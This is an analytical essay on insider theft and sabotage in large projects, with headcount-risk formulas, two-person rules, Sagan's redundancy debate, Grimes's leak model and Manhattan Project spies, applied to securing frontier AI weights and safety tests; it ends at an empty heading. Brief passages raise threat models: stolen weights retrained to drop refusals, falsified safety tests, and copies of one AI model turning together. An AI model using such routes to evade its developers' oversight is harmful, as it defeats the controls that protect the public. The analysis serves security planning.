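# Insider theft and sabotage in projects that need many hired helpers, and what this means for controlling advanced AI

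## What the argument says

Organisations that guard something valuable have to trust the people who work on it, and occasionally one of them steals or damages it. Security specialists call such a person an insider. Armies, banks and weapons laboratories have long dealt with insiders, and over the past decade or so writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether the builders of the most capable AI systems can too. Much of the worry comes from the size of the work, because a project that needs many hired helpers must give many of them access, and any one of them could steal a secret or spoil a result.

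The argument applies, for example, to a company of 500 people that has trained one very capable AI model. The main product of that work is a large file of model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the file has a copy of the model. Some employees study the weights, others run them on servers for customers or maintain the machines, and many know the unpublished training methods.

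1. The project needs many people, and many of them cannot do their jobs without access to something worth stealing or damaging.
2. Each of them has some chance, perhaps a very small one, of turning against the project. A grievance or a conviction may do it, or a rival or a state may recruit them or threaten their family.
3. Vetting, which means checking a person's background and conduct before and during access, misses some of these people.
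4. A single betrayal can do very large harm.
5. Those in charge cannot fully judge what a helper is able to do with the access, since they often hired the helper for skills that they lack themselves.

If all five hold, a serious betrayal becomes more likely with every person the company adds, and its leaders will probably not know beforehand who will commit it or how. This does not show that such a project can't be run safely, because the risk depends on how many people have access, and 500 employees need not all be able to copy the file. *Protecting Against Leakers* (Schneier, 2013) gives the usual answer, compartmentalisation, which limits each worker to the access and information their own task requires. If the company can ensure that only twelve people have access to the weights, and that none of them can use it alone, the risk has to be reassessed for that much smaller group.

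### What would support each premise

The number of people who need access depends on how the work is organised, and the published estimates for AI companies are rough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* (2024) that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks. He also guessed that only dozens at any one company need the implementation details of a given breakthrough. These figures are one man's impressions, and they aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all the secrets at all the companies and the second covers one secret at one company. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a good part of the access in 2024 was habit, which a company could change.

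Estimating the chance that a person turns, and the share of such people that vetting catches, requires counts of past betrayals and trials of screening methods, but this evidence is thin. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer describe personnel security as a body of customs, many of which have "little solid basis in evidence". They add that the best insiders may never be found, so any count is a minimum. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the American research organisation RAND, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that human spying has a weaker academic community than cybersecurity and that much less of it becomes public. There are therefore no good grounds for a company to assume that its vetting works, or for a critic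 to put a number on how often it fails.

The best evidence of how much harm one betrayal can do is historical. Secret weapons programmes and germ laboratories have records going back decades, long enough for the consequences to show, while the record of AI companies is short and consists partly of allegations. We can use mathematics to calculate how small individual chances of betrayal add up across a workforce, but only by assuming what those chances are. It is hard to know what supervisors can and cannot judge when the helpers are human specialists, and harder when the helper is an AI system.

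### Insiders, and four things they are accused of

Martin and Mercer, writing for RUSI, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting, or intending to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Legitimate access distinguishes an insider from a burglar or an outside hacker. Their definition includes a spy who has not yet acted, which is useful for a security officer but makes insiders hard to count, since intentions leave few records. It is easier to work with a narrower definition, in which an insider is a person or system trusted with access who uses that access against the project's interest.

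*Theft* is taking secrets or assets out of the project for oneself, a rival or a state. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that money is often only part of the motive. Intelligence services, he said, look for what a person already believes and build a cause around it, so that the recruit can see the theft as right. Sometimes they don't need to deceive anyone. Ana Montes, an analyst in the US intelligence community, openly disagreed with American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and approached her, and she passed it secrets from 1985 to 2001. Recruiters can also coerce people, and a well-funded state may train a strong candidate of its own and get them hired by the company. Because that person works for the state from the start, managers have no change in loyalty to notice.

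*Sabotage* is deliberately damaging the project's work, openly or secretly. Grievance seems to matter more here. A study of insider cyber-sabotage cited in The Conversation's *How governments and companies can prevent the next insider attack* found that 92 per cent of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion, and that colleagues or managers already saw more than half of the culprits as disgruntled. These findings are useful to managers, but they cover only people who committed sabotage, so they don't show how many demoted employees ever do. They also come only from cases that somebody detected and traced to a person. A saboteur working for a foreign state would have good reason to seem content, and would be less likely to appear in such a sample.

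In *careless leaking*, an employee gives away secrets without intending any betrayal, as when an engineer explains too much at a conference or a party and a competitor is listening. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on 20 experts, counts such slips among the major risks and says that technical controls alone cannot address them. Careless employees may cause as large a loss as thieves, but they are not insiders in the sense above, and vetting for loyalty would do little to find them.

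*Whistleblowing* is disclosing wrongdoing or danger to people who can act on it. It may break the same confidentiality agreement that theft breaks, but its purpose is different and it usually requires disclosing less. A regulator who needs to know that a company ignored a failed safety test doesn't need the model weights. In practice whistleblowing and theft can be hard to tell apart, and recruiters have reason to confuse them. Nevo's examples include an employee who wants more openness about what a model can do and believes that the contact is a journalist, and another who thinks that AI progress should slow down. Either might sincerely feel like a whistleblower while giving a state what it wanted. An employer may also find it convenient to call a whistleblower a leaker, so a company's label for a case is weak evidence of what happened.

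### What a thief gains

Model weights are worth stealing because the thief avoids nearly all the expense of developing the model. RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), calls them the crown jewels of an AI organisation. Nevo, who worked on that study, cited estimates to Rodriguez and Harris of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, before the cost of talent and infrastructure. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also escapes the monitoring that a company can apply to its customers, and can retrain the stolen copy until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

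Stolen weights become outdated as better models are released, but how much this matters depends on the thief. For a country trying to keep up in a commercial race, the weights lose value by the month. Someone who wants to use a model for one terrible act can do so even if the company has since released a stronger one, and this case worried Nevo most.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models stronger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A thief who takes such a method gets no working model, but gains what the RAND team calls a generative advantage, the ability to build better models again and again. This advantage is worth little without the computers, data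 and engineers to use it. The team's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for tuning a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that obtained it before publication would still have had no finished model, but every model it trained afterward would have been better.

The claim that many people must have access is stronger for algorithmic secrets than for weights. A company can restrict which people and programs reach the machines that store the weights. Algorithmic secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some of the most important ones can be explained in a few sentences. The RAND team states as a general rule that the more employees or contractors work with an insight, the higher the risk of losing it.

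Aschenbrenner gives a counterexample in Situational Awareness. People at quantitative trading firms told him that an hour's talk with a competitor would wipe out their firm's edge, yet he writes that these firms keep their secrets. The evidence is second-hand, and he would be less likely to hear about firms that failed to keep theirs. But it does count against the idea that a short secret known to many employees must soon get out.

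### Why hidden sabotage may be worse

If someone steals a company's AI model, the company may lose its lead and dangerous people may gain a powerful tool, but the company's own copy is unchanged and its staff know as much about it as before. After hidden sabotage, the staff no longer have reliable knowledge of their model. For example, an employee might falsify the results of a safety test so that a dangerous model appears harmless. The company would then release the model in good faith, and everyone who relied on the test would be misled. This harm doesn't require a rival with computers and engineers. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the strongest version of this argument, claiming that sabotage is sufficient for catastrophe.

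Whether sabotage is worse than theft depends on what happens afterwards. A company that discovers tampering can sometimes return to an earlier version and repeat the work, but nobody can recall a stolen file. Theft can also harm safety indirectly by reducing a developer's lead over rivals. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years gives a developer time to be careful, while a lead of one or two months means a race without that time. The case for ranking hidden sabotage as worse is strongest when a project has one chance to get something right and relies on its own tests to know whether it has.

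Research has focused mostly on theft. Nevo described RAND's 2024 study as specifically about keeping model weights confidential, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss tampering only where it relates to keeping methods secret.

### Who has made the argument about AI

The general form of the argument is not specific to AI. Schneier made most of it in 2013, without the numbers, when he wrote that organisations need trusted people without necessarily knowing whether they are trustworthy.

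Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an early and widely read book on the dangers of machines more capable than people, comes close to making the argument. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom divides the control problem into two parts: getting employees to do what a project's sponsor wants, and getting an AI to do what its developer wants. Commentary on the book at the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, compares the first part to the trouble shareholders have with managers, for which share-based pay and oversight are familiar remedies. Bostrom also thought standard management techniques apply to the first part, and he was mainly alarmed by the second. But he warned that a project in a close race might skimp on safeguards against its own staff, with possibly catastrophic results.

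Bostrom was undecided about how large the project would need to be. It might take a large research programme or only a small group, and he did not rule out a lone hacker. He observed that human organisations have difficulty keeping trade secrets, which offsets some of the advantage of being large. He thought an AI system might avoid this problem because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. The book therefore presents unreliable workers mainly as a constraint on human projects.

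By 2024 large AI companies existed and the emphasis had changed. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner is concerned with theft by the Chinese state, and his reasoning depends more on the strength of the attacker than on the number of staff. He thinks companies can defend algorithmic secrets if they vet, separate and closely monitor the few dozen people who need each one, but that protecting weights against a determined state will take government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) names sabotage as well as espionage and asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. This judgement of likelihood is far stronger than the public record of individual cases could establish.

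Nevo gave the version of the argument that depends on headcount. He told Rodriguez and Harris that no head of a leading AI company has 50 employees of whom they can be 98 per cent sure that none would steal the weights if bribed, extorted or won over to a cause. If a company did have 50 people who were each 98 per cent likely to stay honest, and all of them could read the full file, the chance that all 50 would stay honest would be 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. That leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. Nevo concluded that fewer people should have access. However, the 98 per cent is an illustration with no time period attached, and the calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. At 99.9 per cent, the chance of a leak among 50 people falls to about 5 per cent, but it rises to about 39 per cent if all 500 employees of the imaginary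 company have access.

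## Models of how the risk grows with the number of helpers

The figure of 39 per cent for 500 employees comes from a short formula. Let p be the chance that one person with access turns against the project during a year. If people turn independently of one another, the chance of at least one insider among N people is one minus the chance that all of them stay loyal:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The earlier figures of about 5 per cent for 50 people and 39 per cent for 500 are based on a p of 0.1 per cent a year, a value chosen purely for illustration. For 5,000 people, the same p gives 99.3 per cent. While the risk is small, it is close to N times p, so ten times as many people bring nearly ten times the risk. As N grows further, the risk levels off because it can't exceed 100 per cent, but the expected number of insiders keeps growing in proportion to N, from one every two years among 500 people to five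 a year among 5,000.

The risk grows with the number of years in the same way as with the number of people. Fifty people over ten years carry the same 39 per cent risk as 500 people over one year, if p stays constant and the company replaces anyone who leaves. In an interview about the book *Insider Threats*, Stanford News (2017) reported this pattern in national security organisations, where betrayal is improbable on any given day but becomes highly probable over time.

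The answer depends just as strongly on p, as this table of one-year risks shows.

| People with access | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99.3% | almost 100% |

A tenfold error in p changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the headcount. Likewise, vetting that removed half of all future insiders would reduce the risk about as much as halving the number of people with access. For the company of 500, either would cut the risk from 39 to 22 per cent.

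### Who counts towards N

N should count only the people who could do the particular harm. If compartmentalisation leaves twelve of the 500 employees able to copy the weights, the risk of an insider among them is 1.2 per cent a year.

Each asset therefore has its own N. A company might have 12 people who can copy the weights, 60 who understand a secret training method and 200 who can change code on which the safety tests depend. If each person poses a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the yearly risks for the three assets are about 1.2, 6 and 18 per cent. The official access list may be too short, because N should include anyone who can grant access to themselves or others, even if they have never opened the file.

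People also differ in how likely they are to turn, so the exact formula multiplies together each person's own chance of staying loyal. One employee with a 5 per cent chance of turning adds about as much risk as 50 employees with a 0.1 per cent chance each. A company that could identify its few riskiest people would reduce its risk more by moving them away from the weights than by cutting staff generally. Whether anyone can identify them is an empirical question.

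### Requiring two people

Under a two-person rule, a sensitive action needs the agreement of two authorised people, so a lone insider can't complete it. Suppose all 500 employees need access, but the company divides them into 50 teams of ten, and copying the weights takes two people from the same team. Each team contains 45 possible pairs, so there are 2,250 pairs in total. The chance that both members of a given pair turn against the company in the same year is 0.1 per cent of 0.1 per cent, or one in a million. The yearly risk is therefore about 0.2 per cent, less than a hundredth of the 39 per cent risk without the rule, and all 500 employees keep their access.

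That calculation assumes that one person's betrayal has no effect on anyone else's. But an insider who needs a partner has a reason to look for one. If each of the nine colleagues has a 10 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all nine refuse is 0.9 to the ninth power, or 39 per cent. An insider then finds at least one partner 61 per cent of the time, and the yearly risk for the company returns to about 26 per cent. Even if each colleague has only a 1 per cent chance of joining, the risk is 4.4 per cent, roughly twenty times the figure for independent insiders.

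The two-person rule looks strong almost entirely because the chance of two betrayals is calculated by multiplying one very small chance by another. But when the first person recruits the second, the second chance is large. The company needs to know how likely a second betrayal is once the first has happened. The probability p doesn't measure this, because it describes people acting on their own.

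The 26 per cent figure may be too high, because a colleague the insider approaches may report it. Suppose the insider asks colleagues one at a time, and each has a 10 per cent chance of joining and a 30 per cent chance of reporting the approach, which ends the attempt. The company's risk then falls to about 12 per cent. Smaller groups also reduce the risk, because the insider has fewer people to ask. With 250 separate pairs instead of 50 teams, and the original 10 per cent chance of joining, the risk is about 5 per cent. Both changes reduce the risk by more than the bare rule would suggest, and a company can influence both.

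Betrayals may also cluster without any recruitment if they share a cause, such as a bitter merger or a political crisis. If everyone's p were 1 per cent in one year out of ten and zero in the other nine, the average would still be 0.1 per cent. But the yearly chance of at least one insider, averaged over the years, would drop from 39 to about 10 per cent, because the betrayals would all fall in the bad years. The chance of two in the same team would rise from 0.2 to about 1.9 per cent. Dependence between people therefore makes the headcount formula too pessimistic and the two-person calculation too optimistic. Copies of one AI model would be the extreme case, since whatever turned one copy might turn all of them.

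### When more guards make a site less safe

Guards are helpers too, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding more of them can increase the danger they are there to reduce. Many American experts had wanted more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Engineers add spare parts to a machine so that it keeps working when one part fails, a practice known as redundancy. This reasoning requires the parts to fail independently of one another, and Sagan objected that people, and some machines, do not.

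Sagan's main example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces, concerns aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures are destructive. If each engine also has a 10 per cent chance of failing, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of losing the aircraft falls from 10 per cent with one engine to 8.2 per cent with two, then rises to 11.5 per cent with three.

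The headcount formula gives the same pattern for guards. Suppose each honest guard has a 25 per cent chance of failing to stop an attack, each guard has a 0.1 per cent chance of working for the attackers, and one traitor is enough to defeat the whole force. An attack on a site with one guard then succeeds about 25 per cent of the time. With five guards, the success rate falls to 0.6 per cent. Beyond that, more guards add almost no protection but keep raising the chance of a traitor, so the success rate climbs to 1 per cent with ten guards and 4.9 per cent with fifty.

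The weak assumption in Sagan's model is that one traitor is enough to defeat a guard force. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) observed that one turncoat among five defenders facing three attackers is a serious problem, while one among twenty probably makes little difference. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. Bunn noted that Russian nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version. If defeating the force takes two traitors, and guards turn independently, the chance of a successful attack on ten guards falls from 1 per cent to about 0.005 per cent. With fifty guards it rises to about 0.12 per cent. Adding guards therefore still raises the risk, as Sagan argued, but the increase is much smaller and comes at larger force sizes.

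Sagan's other two mechanisms do not require a traitor. In *social shirking*, people make less effort because they expect a colleague to deal with the problem. According to Bunn, Sagan's illustration started with a guard who is 75 per cent effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness for each guard added, so that a force of six was useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard leaves colleagues with 85 per cent of their previous effectiveness, and the force's effectiveness no longer fell to zero. When he used 95 per cent, the force soon became almost completely effective and remained so well beyond fifteen guards. He pointed out that no public data show which of these assumptions is right. He thought mock attacks on nuclear sites could provide some data, although guards who know they are being tested may shirk less.

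*Overcompensation* means taking more risk because a safeguard seems to permit it. Sagan's example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Four senior managers at the company that made the rocket boosters at first supported postponing the launch because of unusually cold weather. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that a second rubber seal was meant to hold if the first one leaked, but the cold stiffened both seals. An AI company could make the same mistake with the two-person rule. Suppose only twelve people have access to the weights, each can act alone, and the risk is 1.2 per cent a year. The company then introduces the rule, trusts the 0.2 per cent figure and gives all 500 employees access. If insiders can recruit one in ten of their colleagues, the actual risk rises to 26 per cent.

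Rapid growth may also raise p. Bunn listed ways that hurried expansion could weaken a guard force, including shorter background checks, lower hiring standards and tired staff, and cited interviews suggesting that some American nuclear plants had these problems after 2001. If a company grows quickly from 50 to 500 people with access, and each of the 450 newcomers is twice as likely to turn as the original staff, the yearly risk is 61 per cent, compared with 39 per cent if everyone were as unlikely to turn as the original staff.

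*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes a computer simulation of this spiral. In an earlier version of the work, the chance of infiltration rose whenever the number of guards outgrew the organisation's capacity to supervise them. Security improved at first, then fell before reaching the level the public wanted. Managers responded by hiring more guards, which made the infiltration worse. Shirking aggravated the decline, while overcompensation left the site more exposed to it but did not start it. The simulation holds the capacity for supervision fixed while the force grows, so its assumptions almost guarantee some reversal of this kind. Its practical use is for identifying the condition that matters, which is whether supervision grows as fast as the staff.

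### Work that the employer cannot judge

Supervision is difficult when the supervisor doesn't understand the work. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem. The principal hires an agent to do something, but the agent has their own interests and knows things the principal doesn't. The principal can't see what kind of person the agent is before hiring them, or everything they do afterwards. The usual remedy is to pay for results, which works fairly well for salespeople because anyone can count sales.

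Paying for correct results works badly when a company hires an engineer to find out whether its AI model could help someone build a weapon. If the engineer reports that it could not, the directors can't tell whether the model is safe or the test was careless or falsified, because they lack the skill to repeat it. They therefore can't make pay depend on whether the answer is correct. Paying a bonus when the model passes would give even an honest engineer a reason to look less hard for problems.

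Punishment has a similar limit. An agent who cares only about personal gain will stay honest if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the reward for cheating. If a rival offers $10 million, and the agent regards prison and disgrace as being as bad as losing $20 million, the chance of getting caught must be above 50 per cent. That chance may be far lower for work that nobody else in the company understands. An agent who has been a foreign spy from the start may expect to leave the country before any trial, and one who acts from conviction may not think in terms of gain at all, so perhaps no realistic penalty would deter them.

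Slow detection also lets insiders accumulate. At 0.1 per cent a year, 500 people produce one new saboteur every two years on average. If managers take an average of four years to discover each one, about two will be active at any time. This matters a great deal for sabotage, where the damage can continue until someone notices, and less for theft, which may take one evening.

The directors could hire a second expert to check the first. This helps if that person is competent and independent, but the directors are no better able to judge the second expert than the first. Checking may also become lax. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a theoretical paper, shows that adding redundancy can make a team less reliable, even when money is no constraint, because members rely on one another's effort. The two-person rule has the same weakness. If one employee approves requests that only the other understands,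 the second signature adds almost no protection, and the formula for a single insider applies again.

### Losses that nobody can bound

To decide how much to spend on preventing betrayals, a company would usually multiply their likelihood by their cost. If 500 people with access commit one betrayal every two years on average, and each costs $100 million, the expected loss is $50 million a year. Limiting access to 50 people would save $45 million a year, which the company can compare with the cost of slower work.

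The comparison fails when nobody can put an upper limit on the damage one helper might do. Suppose that 90 per cent of betrayals cost $100 million, 9 per cent cost $1 billion, 0.9 per cent cost $10 billion, and so on, with each loss ten times larger and ten times rarer than the one before. Each size of loss then adds $90 million to the average. If the largest possible loss is $10 billion, the average betrayal costs about $270 million. If it is $1 trillion, the average is about $450 million, and if losses have no upper limit, there is no finite average. If losses grow faster than they become rarer, the largest ones account for nearly all of the expected cost.

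Experience gives little warning of this. A company with twenty past betrayals drawn from that ladder would have about an 80 per cent chance of never having seen a loss of $10 billion or more. It might honestly report that insiders cost it a few hundred million dollars each, and so underestimate the risk of the largest losses, which matter most.

Real losses have a ceiling because there is a limited amount to lose, so the expected loss is finite. But its size depends mainly on the analyst's guess at that ceiling. Halving the number of people with access still halves the expected loss, but the company can't tell from this whether the remaining half is tolerable.

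A company could instead choose a level of harm it must avoid and the chance of that harm it will accept. If it wants the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in 10,000, and 500 people produce half a betrayal a year, then no more than one betrayal in 5,000 can be catastrophic. With twelve people, the limit loosens to about one in 120. This approach usefully draws attention to how much damage one person's access permits, which the company may be able to restrict even if it knows little about anyone's motives. The company still needs a value for p, and someone has to judge which betrayals would be catastrophic.

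The possibility of unlimited losses is also a poor reason to hire as few people as possible. An extra employee might steal the weights, but might also notice a fault that would otherwise have caused a disaster. If nobody can bound the harm from either the theft or the fault, multiplying probabilities by losses can't determine whether hiring that employee is worth the risk.

### Estimating p from exposed secrets

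The best-known attempt to replace an assumed p with one drawn from history comes from a study of conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a large group could hide something like a faked moon landing. He assumed that a single leak from any member, deliberate or accidental, would expose the secret. The chance of exposure within t years is then

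L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and φ is again the headcount formula, which Grimes used as the expected number of fatal leaks per year. The first expression is the standard one for events that occur at random at a steady rate. Under it, a person who has kept quiet for twenty years is as likely to talk this year as a newcomer.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that employees exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each came out.

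| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Using the lowest estimate, about four leaks per million people per year, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 per cent chance of exposure, or about 1,250 people for ten years. A moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure in under four years.

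Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed one, so the formula never gives more than one expected leak a year, however many people know the secret. Even if the whole world knew, the chance of exposure would take three years to reach 95 per cent. The model therefore understates the risk of exposure for enormous conspiracies, though the effect is negligible for a few thousand people at Grimes's lowest rate.

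Readers found a more serious error within days. In Grimes's graphs for groups that shrink as members die, the chance that the secret had already come out rose to a peak and then declined. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes had put a changing leak rate into a formula that holds only for a constant one. In *Correction* (2016), he replaced tφ with the sum of the leak rate over the whole period, so the curves could only rise. His main results did not change, because they assumed a constant number of people. He later used the corrected form in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

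The correction did not address the shortage of data. In the thread that nmrqip started, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases, one of which gave a figure more than 50 times the others. Chris Bauch, the paper's editor, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defence of Grimes's conclusion about huge hoaxes, which depends only on a minimum rate. It is less useful for estimating the actual risk in a company of 500, for which the lowest rate gives about 0.2 per cent a year and the highest about 11 per cent.

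The philosopher Kurtis Hagen made the most detailed case against the estimates in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He objected that Grimes had counted whole institutions. The 30,000 people in the NSA case were the agency's entire staff, and Grimes accepted that far fewer would have known about the programme. This matters because a single exposed secret gives only a rough estimate of N times p. If 1,000 people knew, the estimate of p rises thirtyfold. Grimes inflated N on purpose to get a cautious minimum for p, which makes his figure unsuitable as a best guess.

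Other objections would lower the estimate of p. Hagen points out that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so a sample of exposed ones overstates how readily people talk. If nine equally large secrets had stayed hidden for every one in the sample, the true rate would be about a tenth of the estimate. Grimes acknowledged the possible bias but thought that his other choices outweighed it. Hagen also disputes the 25 years for Tuskegee. Grimes counted from 1947, when penicillin was available and the doctors withheld it, but they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers the Tuskegee estimate by more than a third.

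Hagen's remaining criticism is that one leak is often not enough to expose a secret. He cites employees and a telephone technician who described NSA surveillance, with little result, years before Edward Snowden produced documents. But someone who sells model weights doesn't have to persuade the public, as a whistleblower does, only a buyer who can test the file. For theft, it is therefore reasonable to assume that one insider may be enough.

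The three cases are also a poor guide to theft because in each of them an employee revealed conduct that he thought wrong. The rate of whistleblowing at institutions with something shameful to hide could be well above or below the rate at which people steal from a project they believe in. Grimes's method needs a date on which the secret came out, so it can't be applied to thefts that nobody notices or to sabotage that passes for an ordinary mistake.

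## Spies and saboteurs in weapons, nuclear and germ research

Secret weapons programmes are better evidence about theft and sabotage than the scandals Grimes studied, because rival states wanted what these programmes had. The best-documented case is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran it. The Soviet Union, then an ally, had several spies inside the project.

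### Half a million workers

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in mid-1944 and had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, according to a Nuclear Secrecy Blog post that draws on a once-secret personnel report. Many workers soon left. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, a fifth of the construction workforce turned over every month. The post estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, never had more than a couple of thousand workers.

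Groves relied on compartmentalisation. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history, describes rules under which employees worked in small teams that were barred from discussing one another's work. Managers divided up the factory blueprints so that no one person could learn much from them, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers to hide their purpose. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, the vast majority of workers never knew what the project was for. Groves had hundreds of thousands of employees, but he kept N in the headcount formula small for the design of the bomb.

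Los Alamos was an exception. It held the most valuable secrets but also had some of the freest discussion, because its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly scientific meetings. He thought the hardest problems required them, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

Some physicists still thought the rules were too strict. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the policy depressed him and that he would be more useful elsewhere. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because it separated the people who could together have worked out that enough uranium-235 was obtainable. His figure is only an opinion, since he was one of the policy's fiercest critics and nobody can test how long the project would have taken without it.

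The Manhattan Project also put speed ahead of vetting. In 1943 an army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party, and suggested replacing him or keeping him under watch. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance anyway because he considered him essential. Most historians now think that Oppenheimer never spied. Klaus Fuchs, who did spy, came to Los Alamos with the British team, and the Americans relied on British assurances about him.

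### What each spy could reach

Fuchs was a theoretical physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England. He worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, and on implosion, in which explosives squeeze the core of a bomb until it detonates. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Espionage* reports that he passed on detailed designs of the implosion bomb and some early information about the hydrogen bomb. Carr and McGehee (2021), both historians at Los Alamos, write in *The fourth atomic spy* that Fuchs knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had done so much to develop it. His employer could not have kept this knowledge from him without losing his work.

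Theodore Hall, at 19 the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, went looking for a Soviet contact himself rather than being recruited. In October 1944 he visited the American Communist Party's office in New York, and he later gave a Soviet contact a report on the Los Alamos scientists and the basic science of implosion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. More than fifty years later he explained that he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, is suspicious of an explanation given so long afterwards and thinks a teenager's ego may also have mattered. Hall's act was theft, because he secretly gave a weapon design to a government, though he might have called himself a kind of whistleblower. Others with doubts acted differently, including the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the project.

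David Greenglass was an army machinist at Los Alamos. His sister and brother-in-law, Ethel and Julius Rosenberg, recruited him, according to History Is Now Magazine's *How Cold War Era Soviet Spies Shared American Secrets* (2018), although historians still dispute how much Ethel did. Greenglass could describe and sketch parts from the workshop but understood little of the theory behind them. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, the Rosenbergs are the most famous atomic spies, but historians would rank Fuchs or Hall first.

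A fourth spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators. Carr and McGehee think he knew a good deal about those circuits and something about measuring equipment, but had only a limited view of the whole.

George Koval spied on the Manhattan Project at two sites other than Los Alamos. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family, and returned as a trained agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army then drafted him and assigned him to the project. He monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, and later at a plant in Ohio that made polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction. He passed on information about production at both sites. His job was fairly junior, but it gave him broad access because a safety officer has to visit many buildings and ask what is in them.

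### The few and the many

About 2,000 people worked at Los Alamos, and four of them are known to have been spies, or one in 500. The laboratory operated for about two years during the war, so the rate was roughly 0.1 per cent a year. The calculations above assumed the same rate for illustration, but the match is a coincidence, and we can't infer a general rate from one laboratory in the 1940s. For the project as a whole, even twenty spies among 485,000 people would be only one in about 24,000.

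The simplest explanation for the difference is that people elsewhere had less to give away. A Communist who poured concrete at Hanford might have been willing to help the Soviet Union but had nothing it needed. Historians may also have found more spies at Los Alamos because they looked harder there. Wellerstein warns that the focus on the laboratory draws attention away from places such as Oak Ridge.

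Most of the damage seems to have come from a few people with wide access, and the size of the workforce mattered much less. This supports compartmentalisation, but compartmentalisation stops working when a project needs someone to solve problems that cross its internal boundaries. Fuchs had wide access for this reason.

The minor spies may have mattered even if they supplied little new information. Soviet officials did not entirely trust what they received, and a second source could help them judge whether the first was telling the truth. A machinist who confirmed one detail of a physicist's report made the rest of it more believable.

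Groves's officers listened to telephone calls and read mail at Los Alamos, but Wellerstein notes that they caught no spy there. Army and FBI investigators had more success at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, where the National Counterintelligence Center says they found employees who were passing information to Soviet contacts. The laboratories dismissed these employees, and the army drafted some into posts where it could watch them. One former Chicago employee still had highly classified papers in his baggage when security officers traced him to a military post in northern Canada.

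### How much time the Soviet Union saved

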